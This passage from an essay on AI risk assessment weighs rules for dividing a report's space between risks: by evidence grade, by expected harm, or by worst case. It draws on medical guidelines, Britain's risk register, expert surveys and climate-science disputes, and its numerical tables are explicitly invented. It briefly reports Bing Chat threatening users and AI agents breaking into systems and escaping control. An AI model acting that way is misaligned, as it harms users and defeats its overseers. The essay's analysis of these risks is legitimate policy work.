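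These weights are arbitrary, because GRADE ranks evidence but does not measure how far apart the levels are. If the units doubled with each grade, the longest sections would have almost 14 pages and the shortest less than two. The writers would also have to split headings such as "labour markets", because no single grade fits both the present and the possible future harms under them.

The larger difficulty is that medical reviewers do not use evidence grades to decide what to cover. Schünemann and colleagues tell them to choose up to seven outcomes in advance, rank them by importance, and keep them in the table "whether data are available or not". In one of their examples, a review of compression stockings for long flights, the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots rates high. The table also has rows for death and for clots in the lungs, although neither occurred among the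 2,821 participants. Under a strict evidence rule, the symptomless clots would get the most space and death might get none. Likewise, a proven but trivial harm could get the longest chapter in an AI report.

GRADE also rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Its developers name five situations, including "potential catastrophic harm", in which weak evidence can justify a strong recommendation. In *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) give the example of an American medical society that advised against testosterone for men with prostate cancer, although the evidence that it spreads the cancer is weak. Of the 151 strong recommendations they found in eight Irish national guidelines, 96 had only low- or very low-certainty evidence, or no studies at all. Many of these fitted one of the five situations, most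 often a threat to life, but none of the guidelines included this justification. None of the recommendations the team could classify fell under catastrophic harm.

Predictions are harder to grade than past events, but reviewers have some experience with them. WHO uses mathematical models for questions that trials cannot answer, such as how a new outbreak will spread. In *Developing WHO guidelines*, Egger, Johnson and colleagues (2018) found references to modelling in 42 of 185 guidelines, though the guideline writers had rarely assessed the quality of the modelling formally. They think GRADE could cover modelling studies with few changes. But they would not base a recommendation on a model that lacked adequate validation or whose predictions varied widely under plausible assumptions. Epidemiologists can check an outbreak model against earlier epidemics. A model of AI systems permanently escaping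 control has no earlier cases to check against, so by these standards it would be weak evidence.

Medical practice therefore supports a milder rule than the one the critics propose. A report's summary would give each important risk similar space and grade the strength of the evidence for it, while the body could still spend longer on risks with more studies to discuss. Unproven catastrophes would stay in the summary, but readers would see "very low" next to the claim, which would address most of the problem of borrowed authority.

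### Harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent

The main objection to any version of the rule is that the amount of evidence on a risk depends on more than the risk itself. Casper, who helped write the 2024 and 2025 safety reports, argues with colleagues that a policy tied closely to existing evidence will systematically neglect certain problems. Their paper is about regulation, but a rule for dividing pages would have the same weakness.

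Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a language model making hostile statements about an ethnic group, and developers can train models to avoid them. The same models still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect. Much fairness research also concerns race and gender in Western countries, but disadvantage takes different forms in India, which has 22 official languages, religious conflict and a history of caste. If a report gave bias eight pages and divided them by strength of evidence, much of the space could go to openly hostile statements in English. A rule that AI ethics researchers favour could therefore work against some of the people they most want to protect.

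Companies also control part of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outsiders could learn little from it. Casper and colleagues add that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. They compare the industry's influence on research with that of tobacco companies on public health.

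Evidence about an unprecedented disaster may come only when the disaster happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times successfully before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The record was weak evidence of safety, because even if every launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 39% of the time. A careful assessment would also have counted the warnings as evidence.

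Good grading answers part of the objection in the same way. Reviewers can mark evidence down when companies have published selectively or when a laboratory test is a poor guide to real life, but they cannot grade a study that nobody has carried out. Grades can also go out of date quickly. In July 2025 the Brookings commentators saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at an ordinary technician's level, and concluded that there was plenty of time to work on controlling more advanced systems. A year later AI was reportedly writing most of the new code at AI developers. A report that had divided its space by the evidence of mid-2025 would have been badly out of date by its next edition.

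### Research instead of pages

Defenders of the rule can reply that thin evidence calls for more research rather than more pages. A long chapter on a poorly understood risk has to be filled with scenarios and caveats, and readers may learn little from it beyond the first paragraph. The Brookings commentators took roughly this position. They wanted research to continue on AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, but wanted policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent problems.

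Casper and colleagues partly agree with this reply. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay rules about what companies may do with AI, but they think it is also a reason to move quickly on rules that make companies produce information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A government could adopt any of these without first deciding which risk is the most serious.

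But governments had adopted few of these measures when Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025. Britain, which had commissioned the safety report, met one of the 15 aims by having an AI institute. Officials are unlikely to demand data on a danger they have barely read about, so the reply justifies giving the danger a short section but not leaving it out. Even a page could state the grade, what observations would change it and who could collect them.

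Writers who cannot recommend policies can encourage research mainly by pointing out gaps in the evidence, but a brief list of gaps may not be enough. The UN panel's list, for instance, left out loss of control.

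## The case for giving space by probability times severity

Officials can't tell from a list of evidence gaps which gap could hurt the most people. Risk managers in many fields compare risks by expected harm, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. By this measure, a 1% chance of losing £1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of £10. If a risk has several possible outcomes, the analyst adds up the expected harm of each.

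The safety reports already use the idea in their definitions. The glossary of the UK government's interim report defines AI risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But the report gives no probabilities for the largest risks. It says only that researchers debate the likelihood of loss of control, AI-enabled attacks and large-scale effects on jobs, often because they expect different rates of progress in AI and different efforts to limit the risks.

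A critic could ask the writers to finish the calculation by multiplying each risk's probability by its severity, and then divide the pages in proportion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and to put effort into reducing each one in proportion to its expected harm. The standard is only a loose precedent because it covers effort rather than pages.

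Under this rule, fraud gets space for its full severity because it is certain to happen, and a possible catastrophe gets space even if the studies of it are weak. The choice of headings also matters less than when every risk gets equal space, because splitting fake content into scams and sexual deepfakes would not change their combined space.

### An invented example

Suppose a report covers only four risks. All the numbers are invented, and severity is a multiple of the harm from fraud. Fraud has a probability of 1 and a severity of 1, so its expected harm is 1. Labour disruption has a probability of 0.5 and a severity of 5, for an expected harm of 2.5. A pandemic that AI helped cause has a probability of 0.02 and a severity of 1,000, for an expected harm of 20. Loss of control has a severity of 10,000, but experts disagree about its probability.

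The table shows how each rule would divide the space. The evidence grades are 4 for fraud, 3 for labour disruption, 2 for the pandemic and 1 for loss of control.

| Rule | Fraud | Labour disruption | AI-aided pandemic | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Evidence grades | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected harm, loss of control at 0.001 | 3% | 7% | 60% | 30% |
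| Expected harm, loss of control at 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 16% | 81% |
| Expected harm, loss of control at 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 98% |
| Severity alone | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

How the space is divided depends heavily on the probability of loss of control, which is disputed. The other three risks add up to 23.5 units of expected harm. Loss of control adds 10 units if its probability is 0.1% and 1,000 units if it is 10%, and it takes more than half the space once its probability passes about 0.24%. Two people could therefore agree about fraud, jobs and pandemics, and about how bad loss of control would be, and still want very different reports.

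In a report with 51 risk pages, like the 2026 safety report, loss of control would get about 15 pages and fraud one and a half at the lower probability. At the higher probability, loss of control would get almost 50 pages and fraud two or three lines. Better research on fraud could hardly change this second split. Even if a new study showed that fraud was ten times as harmful as previously thought, its share would rise only from 0.1% to 1%.

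Severity is also open to dispute. Judging loss of control to be a tenth as bad would cut its expected harm by nine-tenths, just as judging it a tenth as likely would. Comparing different kinds of harm is harder still. Saeri and colleagues had to put ten kinds on one scale, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, and they ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. A report that divided its pages by expected harm would have to answer such questions, even if it didn't publish the answers.

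### Britain's National Risk Register

The British government scores risks by likelihood and impact in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the accompanying introduction, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

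Officials first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for malicious risks, because these change faster. They also score its impact across seven areas, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy. They then plot each risk on a chart with five bands for likelihood and five for impact. For example, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen has a likelihood of 5–25% and falls in the top impact band, "catastrophic", on the assumption that up to half the population becomes ill.

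Officials score one scenario rather than adding up all the possible outcomes, so the result isn't quite expected harm. For loss of control, the score would depend heavily on which scenario they chose. AI agents disrupting several banks for a week would be much more likely than a permanent loss of control, and much less harmful. The time period matters as well. A threat with a 5% chance of happening in two years has about a 12% chance of happening in five, if nothing else changes, so a cyberattack scored over two years and a flood scored over five can be in the same likelihood band without being equally likely over the same period.

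The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) doesn't allocate pages by risk score either. It gives two pages each to a pandemic and an outbreak of *Xylella fastidiosa*, a plant disease in the lowest impact band. Readers can see from the chart which risk is worse, so the entries don't need to differ in length to show this.

AI has no score of its own in this system. The 2026 guide describes it as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, like climate change. In 2025, the UK Government explained that scoring by probability and impact works less well for such risks because they are systemic and long-lasting. It assesses 26 of them separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). Going by the contents page, AI gets four pages there, and so do fraud and illicit finance.

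AI can still affect the scores of other risks. The officials responsible for each risk have to show how chronic risks could make it worse, and the UK Government gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. But this does not cover the danger of loss of control itself. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to this in the written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said that AI was already in the 2025 register as a chronic risk and that the science ministry had a separate AI risk register that included loss of control.

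The chronic label suits some AI risks, such as a slow decline in the quality of jobs, better than others. An incident in which AI agents broke into a company's systems and kept going would be closer to what the government calls an acute risk, a discrete event that needs an emergency response. Leaving AI unscored spares officials from defending a weak estimate, but it also means nobody can compare loss of control over AI with a pandemic on the register's chart.

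### Logarithmic scales and caps

The register's scales reduce the effect of very large numbers in two ways. First, both scales are logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the value. Each likelihood band, for example, represents a chance about five times as high as the band below. Second, the impact scale is capped. The top band for deaths in the 2025 edition is "more than 1,000", so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed two million.

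Both methods greatly change the answer in the invented example. The logarithmic version in the table below gives each risk one point, plus another for each factor of ten by which its expected harm exceeds that of fraud.

| Way of counting | Loss of control at 0.001 | Loss of control at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain expected harm | 30% | 98% |
| Severity capped at 1,000 | 4% | 81% |
| Severity capped at 100 | 2% | 65% |
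| Logarithmic points | 30% | 46% |

A cap lowers the share of space given to loss of control but leaves most of the disagreement. The logarithmic scale narrows the disagreement considerably, and fraud keeps at least 11% of the space in either case. This makes some sense because a reader usually learns less from the tenth page on a risk than from the first, so a risk with a thousand times the expected harm does not need a thousand times the pages.

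However, the writers would have to choose the scale, and they couldn't base that choice on facts about AI. Even the starting point affects the shares. If fraud began with two points instead of one and every other risk also gained a point, the share of loss of control at 0.1 would fall from 46% to 39%. Plain expected harm avoids this problem because it gives the same shares whether the writers count losses in pounds or pence. A cap also involves a moral judgement that all harms above a certain size are equally bad. Many people who worry about catastrophe would reject that, especially for irreversible outcomes.

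Compressed scales can also hide differences between risks. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), for each of 24 AI risks. The five worst risks had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49, so a report that used those averages would give each about a fifth of the space. But among these five risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe ranged from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design. Shares based on those probabilities would range from 14% to 24%. The average severities are so close partly because the scale counts a catastrophe as only five times as bad as a negligible harm, and only 25% worse than the level below it.

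### How far apart the estimates are

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is one of the newest sources of such numbers. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025. After each round, participants saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments added no further safeguards. For AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, the average was about 17%, falling to 9% if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

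Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that the two sets of estimates are hard to compare, because the tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe. The word covers a very wide range:

| Source | What counts as catastrophic |
|---|---|
| National Risk Register, 2025 | More than 1,000 deaths in the top band |
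| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm |
| Forecasting tournament cited by Saeri and colleagues | 800 million deaths |

In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie define a catastrophe differently, as harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population but from which humanity can eventually recover. Multiplying the survey's 17% by the severity of a disaster that killed 800 million people would greatly overstate the expected harm. Under the survey's financial threshold, a "catastrophe" can be close to everyday losses. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because estimates of current damage were already higher.

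Estimates still differ widely when everyone answers the same question. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. In the invented example, loss of control would get 52% of the space at 0.25% and 98% at 12%.

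Averaging the answers does not remove the difficulty, because the higher estimate largely determines the average. Someone who thinks that 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right should use about 5% when calculating expected harm. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calls such averages misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates's own best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, but Bates preferred to show the whole range of possible values, most of which lay below 3%.

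Other features of the survey make it hard to turn into page shares. The experts chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People may also be more likely to study a risk if they already think it is serious. The categories overlap too. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding up the expected harms would count the same disaster twice.

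The survey's numbers also support giving space to harms other than loss of control. With pragmatic safeguards in place, the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic, inequality and unemployment 11%, and misalignment 9%. Readers who want space divided by expected harm might therefore have to ask for the return of the environment section that the safety report dropped in 2026. The survey's broad definition of catastrophe may explain part of the result.

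### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Some researchers think that nobody should use such numbers for policy. The best-known version of this argument is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). Narayanan was also a senior adviser to the interim safety report. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss existential risk, mainly human extinction, and consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

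One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to use past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might change by only 20% or so if the insurer chose a different comparison group. AI has never wiped out a species or taken control of a society, so there are no similar cases. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution instead, but neither helps much in estimating how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

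Another way to estimate a probability is to use a reliable theory. Nobody has observed a catastrophic asteroid impact, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for technological progress and government decisions.

That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the wide spread of answers in the 2022 tournament. Most of the participants' written reasons were also ones an ordinary person could have come up with, such as speculation that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

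Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot show whether their estimates for rare events are reliable. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict. The first always reports it. The second does too, except that they never go below 1%, so their forecast for an event with a one-in-a-million chance is 10,000 times too high. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, and under another about a trillion. Underestimates are much easier to detect, because one common method gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. This gives cautious forecasters a reason to overestimate.

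Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's last concern about basing policy on risk estimates is legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why, and that an expert guess of 10% is a poor explanation to give a company that has to stop releasing its models. They accept forecasting as an academic activity and think it may help private decision-makers, but they advise governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay, develops this position. It argues for making society more resilient to AI failures and misuse, and against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

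The objection is stronger against a single number than against a range. Nobody can demonstrate that the chance of extinction is 3% rather than 0.3%, but that doesn't mean the chance is small. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates run too high because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to work on it. They may well be right, but the size of this bias is as hard to measure as the risk.

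The argument also applies less well to smaller disasters. Researchers can draw on past cases to estimate the risk of cyberattacks and pandemics. Since the break-in by OpenAI's agents, they no longer have to rely entirely on analogy to estimate the risk of limited loss of control.

### Declining to estimate still sets a weight

Writers who refuse to estimate a risk's probability still have to decide how many pages to give it. The 2026 safety report gave loss of control eight of its 51 risk pages, or 16%. In the invented example, dividing the pages by expected harm would give loss of control that share if its probability were about 0.04%, or one in 2,300. Giving it no pages would imply a probability of zero, which would be at least as hard to defend as 3%.

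Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the safety report was not written to divide its pages by expected harm, so nobody should attribute a belief in the 0.04% figure to its writers. This is right about their beliefs, but the page counts still imply a weighting, and the writers will have given no reasons for it.

Writers could avoid some of these problems by using the formula more modestly. In the example, loss of control and the pandemic have equal expected harm if the probability of loss of control is 0.2%, so writers can rank them by knowing only whether that probability is higher or lower. They could report this threshold and which experts are on each side of it, without changing the page lengths. This would show officials what the experts disagree about, but it would not settle the ranking, since the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament was well above 0.2% and some of the superforecasters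 were below it.

Writers could also show how they reached an estimate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticises current assessments for testing selectively and leaving their assumptions about priorities undocumented. It proposes adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for systems such as nuclear reactors to trace the paths to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. Readers could then dispute a particular step instead of the final number.

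Breaking a risk into steps doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise, though. If a disaster required three things to go wrong, and the chance of each, given the ones before it, was between 10% and 50%, the overall probability could be from 0.1% to 12.5%. That is slightly wider than the disputed range in the invented example. The National Risk Register's chart shows uncertainty as a line through each risk's dot, and the line for this disaster would run from the lowest likelihood band to the second highest.

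## The case for putting the worst outcomes first

Some people see uncertainty this wide as a reason to give a danger more space. They argue that reports should give extinction and permanent loss of control more space than their estimated probability would justify, because no society could learn from them afterwards.

The best-known statement of this priority is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not compare it with present harms such as scams or biased software, but anyone writing an AI risk report has to, because the report has limited space for all of them.

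### Disasters that nobody can learn from

Societies usually make a technology safer by studying what went wrong. When the United Nations announced its panel's brief on loss of control, panel member Qinghua Lu pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had improved through incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. But Lu warned that these practices may not be enough for AI agents that are more capable and harder to monitor.

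Learning from past incidents suits present harms. As Grey and Segerie note, the AI Incident Database has more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and each may help someone prevent the next. The method fails for existential risks, which they define as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, because prevention has to work the first time.

Some mistakes in how a report divides its space are easier to correct than others. If a report gives ten pages to a danger that turns out to be trivial, its writers can cut the section from the next edition. If it gives too little space to fraud, people will suffer, but new crime figures will expose the mistake. If it gives too little to permanent loss of control, and governments prepare badly as a result and lose control, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. A calculation of expected harm can include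 the size of the loss, but it can't show that new evidence will keep improving the estimate for fraud and may never improve the one for extinction.

In July 2026 the UN panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The choice governments face between acting on thin evidence and waiting for proof is often called the evidence dilemma.

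Humanity can recover from what Grey and Segerie call catastrophes, such as the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed 50–100 million people. Survivors could learn from a disaster like that, so the argument gives special priority only to permanent outcomes. Smaller failures can also warn of larger ones. The break-in by OpenAI's agents, which people were able to stop, gave researchers real evidence about loss of control.

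### Bengio's replies to sceptics

Bengio was already chairing the safety report when he replied to 13 common objections in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. His main demand is that anyone who thinks there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, because nobody knows how to get a smarter-than-human AI system to behave as its developers intend. He invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a grave danger before they are certain of it.

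One objection compares worry about AI with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because being wrong would mean an infinite loss. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it would justify any precaution. Bengio answers that the chance isn't tiny, and that the losses don't have to be infinite because many lesser disasters would also be unacceptable. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction-level harm at 5%. Bengio's point about probability holds even if that figure is far too high. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament was 0.38%, or about one in 260, and people routinely insure against smaller chances.

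Other sceptics dismiss the danger because nobody can calculate it. Bengio treats expert estimates much like economists' long-term predictions, as a useful signal that governments shouldn't base policy on alone. This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position than it first appears. But unlike them, he thinks people can still reason about what would happen if someone built a superintelligent system with dangerous goals, and that the size of the possible loss makes the question urgent even without a calculated probability.

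Bengio has also heard requests to stop talking about catastrophe because it takes attention from human rights. He replies that nobody tells campaigners to stop talking about climate change in case it hurts the discussion of child labour. This comparison suits public debate better than a report. In a three-page executive summary, an extra paragraph on extinction has to replace something else or make the summary longer.

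Someone can want the worst outcomes put first without wanting a report mostly about extinction. Bengio wants extreme risks to get "special attention", if only to make sure their probability is infinitesimal, but also thinks severe threats to democracy and human rights deserve much more attention than they get. Bengio had the final say over the 2025 safety report, which gave loss of control ten of its 87 pages on risks.

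### Extinction as one item on a list

AI safety researchers can object to the form of the reports as well as to the page counts. In the 2025 executive summary, loss of control was seventh of 13 risks and got no more sentences than bias. Readers could not see from the layout that loss of control could be permanent for everyone. The UN panel also grouped loss of control with bias, deception and sycophancy. That grouping makes sense to an engineer looking for a common cause, but it is less useful to an official who has to decide what to deal with first, because it puts chatbot flattery alongside a possible end of human control.

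In their textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie want people to organise risks by scope and severity "rather than treating all AI risks as equally important", though they aren't reviewing any report. Yet they arrange most of their own chapter by cause, going from misuse to misalignment to systemic risks, much as the safety reports do. A short section near the start sorts risks by severity into local, catastrophic and existential. A consensus assessment could add a similar section without rearranging the rest of the report, and this would answer most of the objection to the list.

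The word "safety" has always covered more than preventing the worst disasters. Car safety includes preventing broken wrists, and a patient harmed by a faulty medical chatbot has a safety complaint in the ordinary sense. The *International AI Safety Report* covered copyright and market concentration in 2025. A researcher who worries about extinction could object that a word this broad no longer marks the gravest cases, and that a ministry could claim to be working on AI safety when all its staff were working on copyright. The objection applies less to the 2026 edition, which dropped both topics. A phrase such as "irreversible risks" would mark the gravest cases more clearly than an attempt to reclaim "safety".

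### The argument that climate science neglected the worst cases

Climate scientists have already had this dispute, with better data. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers knew too little about how global warming could cause societal collapse or even human extinction. They defined extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100. Emissions at the time put the world on course for 2.1 °C to 3.9 °C, so warming at the lower end of this "extreme" range was quite likely.

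"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper on catastrophic climate change, stresses that the distribution of possible warming has a "fat tail", which means that very high values are more likely than people might expect. The IPCC's best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 3 °C, with an 18% chance that the figure was above 4.5 °C. Damage probably rises faster than temperature, which makes the tail matter more.

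Kemp and colleagues thought researchers had neglected these cases for several reasons. Governments had set targets of 1.5 °C and 2 °C, so scientists studied those. Climate scientists feared being called alarmist and tended to "err on the side of least drama", and the IPCC's need for consensus could add to their caution. Complex chains of events, such as a drought that raises food prices and then contributes to a war, are also harder to study than a single heatwave. In one review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict.

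Kemp and colleagues' case for studying the worst outcomes draws on minimax, a decision rule that ranks policies by their worst results. Suppose one policy always causes a loss of 5 units, while another usually causes none but could cause a loss of 100. Minimax favours the first, however unlikely the loss of 100. Kemp and colleagues consider the rule especially suitable when nobody can assign objective probabilities. They point out that the rule applies to remedies too. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might improve the most likely outcome, but if something interrupted the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly, and the result could be worse than the warming the particles had offset.

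"Climate Endgame," a 2022 paper, called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. The IPCC had published 14 special reports by then, none on that subject. Its May 2026 description of its current programme lists one special report, on cities.

### Counting temperatures in IPCC reports

Part of the evidence for neglect came from *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), which Kemp co-wrote. The researchers searched six IPCC reports published between 2013 and 2019 for temperatures in the form "X °C". They then compared how often each temperature appeared with how probable that amount of warming was, using probabilities that the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman published in 2015.

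They focused on two concentrations of carbon dioxide, 550 and 700 parts per million (ppm). The air then contained just over 410 ppm. These were the results for 700 ppm:

| Warming | Probability | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C and above | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6 °C and above | 10% | Under 1% |

More than half of all the mentions were of 1.5 °C. One of the six reports, which governments had requested, was specifically about 1.5 °C of warming. Without that report the share fell, but 1.5 °C still came up more often than its probability would justify.

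Jehn and colleagues checked the mentions of 5–10 °C by hand and found that many had nothing to do with global warming. The 2014 report on impacts, for instance, mentioned 8 °C only three times, once for the Arctic and once for the temperature that suits salmon. Counting such mentions made high temperatures look better covered than they were.

The choice of concentration matters more. At 550 ppm, the level Jehn and colleagues expected if governments carried out their stated policies, coverage roughly matched the probabilities once the researchers left out the 1.5 °C report. The gap is therefore large if emissions stay high and much smaller if governments carry out those policies. Jehn and colleagues also acknowledged that counting mentions does not measure the quality of the research behind them.

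Even at its strongest, the result from Jehn and colleagues supports a weaker claim than the one about extinction. They mainly complained that the IPCC had neglected probable outcomes, because 3 °C was the most likely amount of warming at 700 ppm. Someone who thinks reports should divide their space by probability could agree with them.

### What the critics counted instead

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, got the opposite result by counting mentions of scenarios. Of the standard emissions scenarios that climate researchers use, the one with the highest emissions, known in its successive versions as RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, accounted for about half of the mentions in the IPCC's two most recent reports on impacts. Burgess and colleagues considered that scenario implausible. They thought extreme cases were already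 getting too much attention, and that calls for more could crowd out research on likelier futures.

They also thought that talk of catastrophe could do damage. Mistaken predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Pielke, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, added that politicians such as UN Secretary-General António Guterres already use apocalyptic language.

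*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that using a high-emissions scenario does not make a paper a study of catastrophe. Researchers could use RCP8.5 to estimate maize harvests without studying whether a government would fall. Disaster could also begin at any of five stages: emissions, the planet's response, the direct impacts, the fragility of societies, and people's reactions. If each stage had an independent 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe would still be about 5%.

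This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody measured the 99%. If it were 99.9%, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5%. But the distinction between hot and catastrophic scenarios is sound, so the two sides were partly counting different things.

New climate scenarios complicate the claim of neglect. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) replaced the old scenarios with a set that has lower maximum emissions, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) quote their explanation that the old high emissions "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. This supports Burgess and colleagues on emissions, but extreme warming is still possible. Temperatures could rise by more than 4 °C by 2100, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7* from IAMC, a consortium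 of climate modellers. Because climate policy helped make the high emissions implausible, warnings about them may have helped to prevent them.

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from six rounds of IPCC reports and from ten American and British news outlets. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the technical evidence, and newspapers leaned further that way when they covered the summaries. The writers mostly did this by choosing higher figures within the accepted ranges, and hardly ever by choosing the worst emissions scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for the least drama. It does not contradict Jehn's count, because a report can neglect 4 °C of warming and also choose the more alarming figures for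 2 °C.

### What a similar count could show about AI

A program could easily count how often AI reports mention "loss of control" or "extinction", but it would make more mistakes than the search for temperatures did. It could miscount "bias", which can mean discrimination or a flaw in a study, and it would miss the UN panel's summary, which discusses loss of control without using that phrase.

The lack of a standard for comparison is a bigger obstacle. Jehn and colleagues could compare mentions with probabilities because the planet will warm by only one amount, so the probabilities of all the possible amounts add up to 100%. Fraud, job losses and loss of control can all happen, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. If someone applied the method to the 2026 safety report, loss of control would look greatly overrepresented, because it gets 16% of the risk pages while AI experts'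 median estimate of the probability of extinction is 3%. That comparison would be meaningless, because fraud is certain and by the same standard should get all the pages.

A count could be more useful within a single risk. Researchers could sort every sentence about cyberattacks by the damage it describes, from a stolen password to a failed power grid, and see what share covers the worst cases. They could also use the method of Galiani and colleagues to match each claim in an executive summary with its source in the body and check whether the summary makes the danger sound more or less serious. Repeating such a count for each edition would show how the emphasis changed. It would not show whether the emphasis was right, since that depends on the disputed probabilities and on how much weight a reader gives to irreversible harm.

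### Imaginary disasters and ways to limit them

Taken literally, the rule that the worst outcome comes first lets anyone displace the top risk by imagining a worse one. In the earlier invented example, severity alone gave loss of control 91% of the space. Suppose someone adds a fifth risk, a machine that destroys all life in the galaxy, with a severity of 1,000,000. The new risk would take 99% of the space, and this made-up number alone would cut loss of control, the risk that the rule's supporters want to promote, to 1%.

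If extinction is infinitely bad, every possible cause of it has infinite expected harm, so nobody can rank a plausible cause above a far-fetched one. The same is true of remedies that might themselves lead to extinction. Someone could claim that slowing AI down would leave humanity without a defence against some future plague, and that risk would get the same infinite weight.

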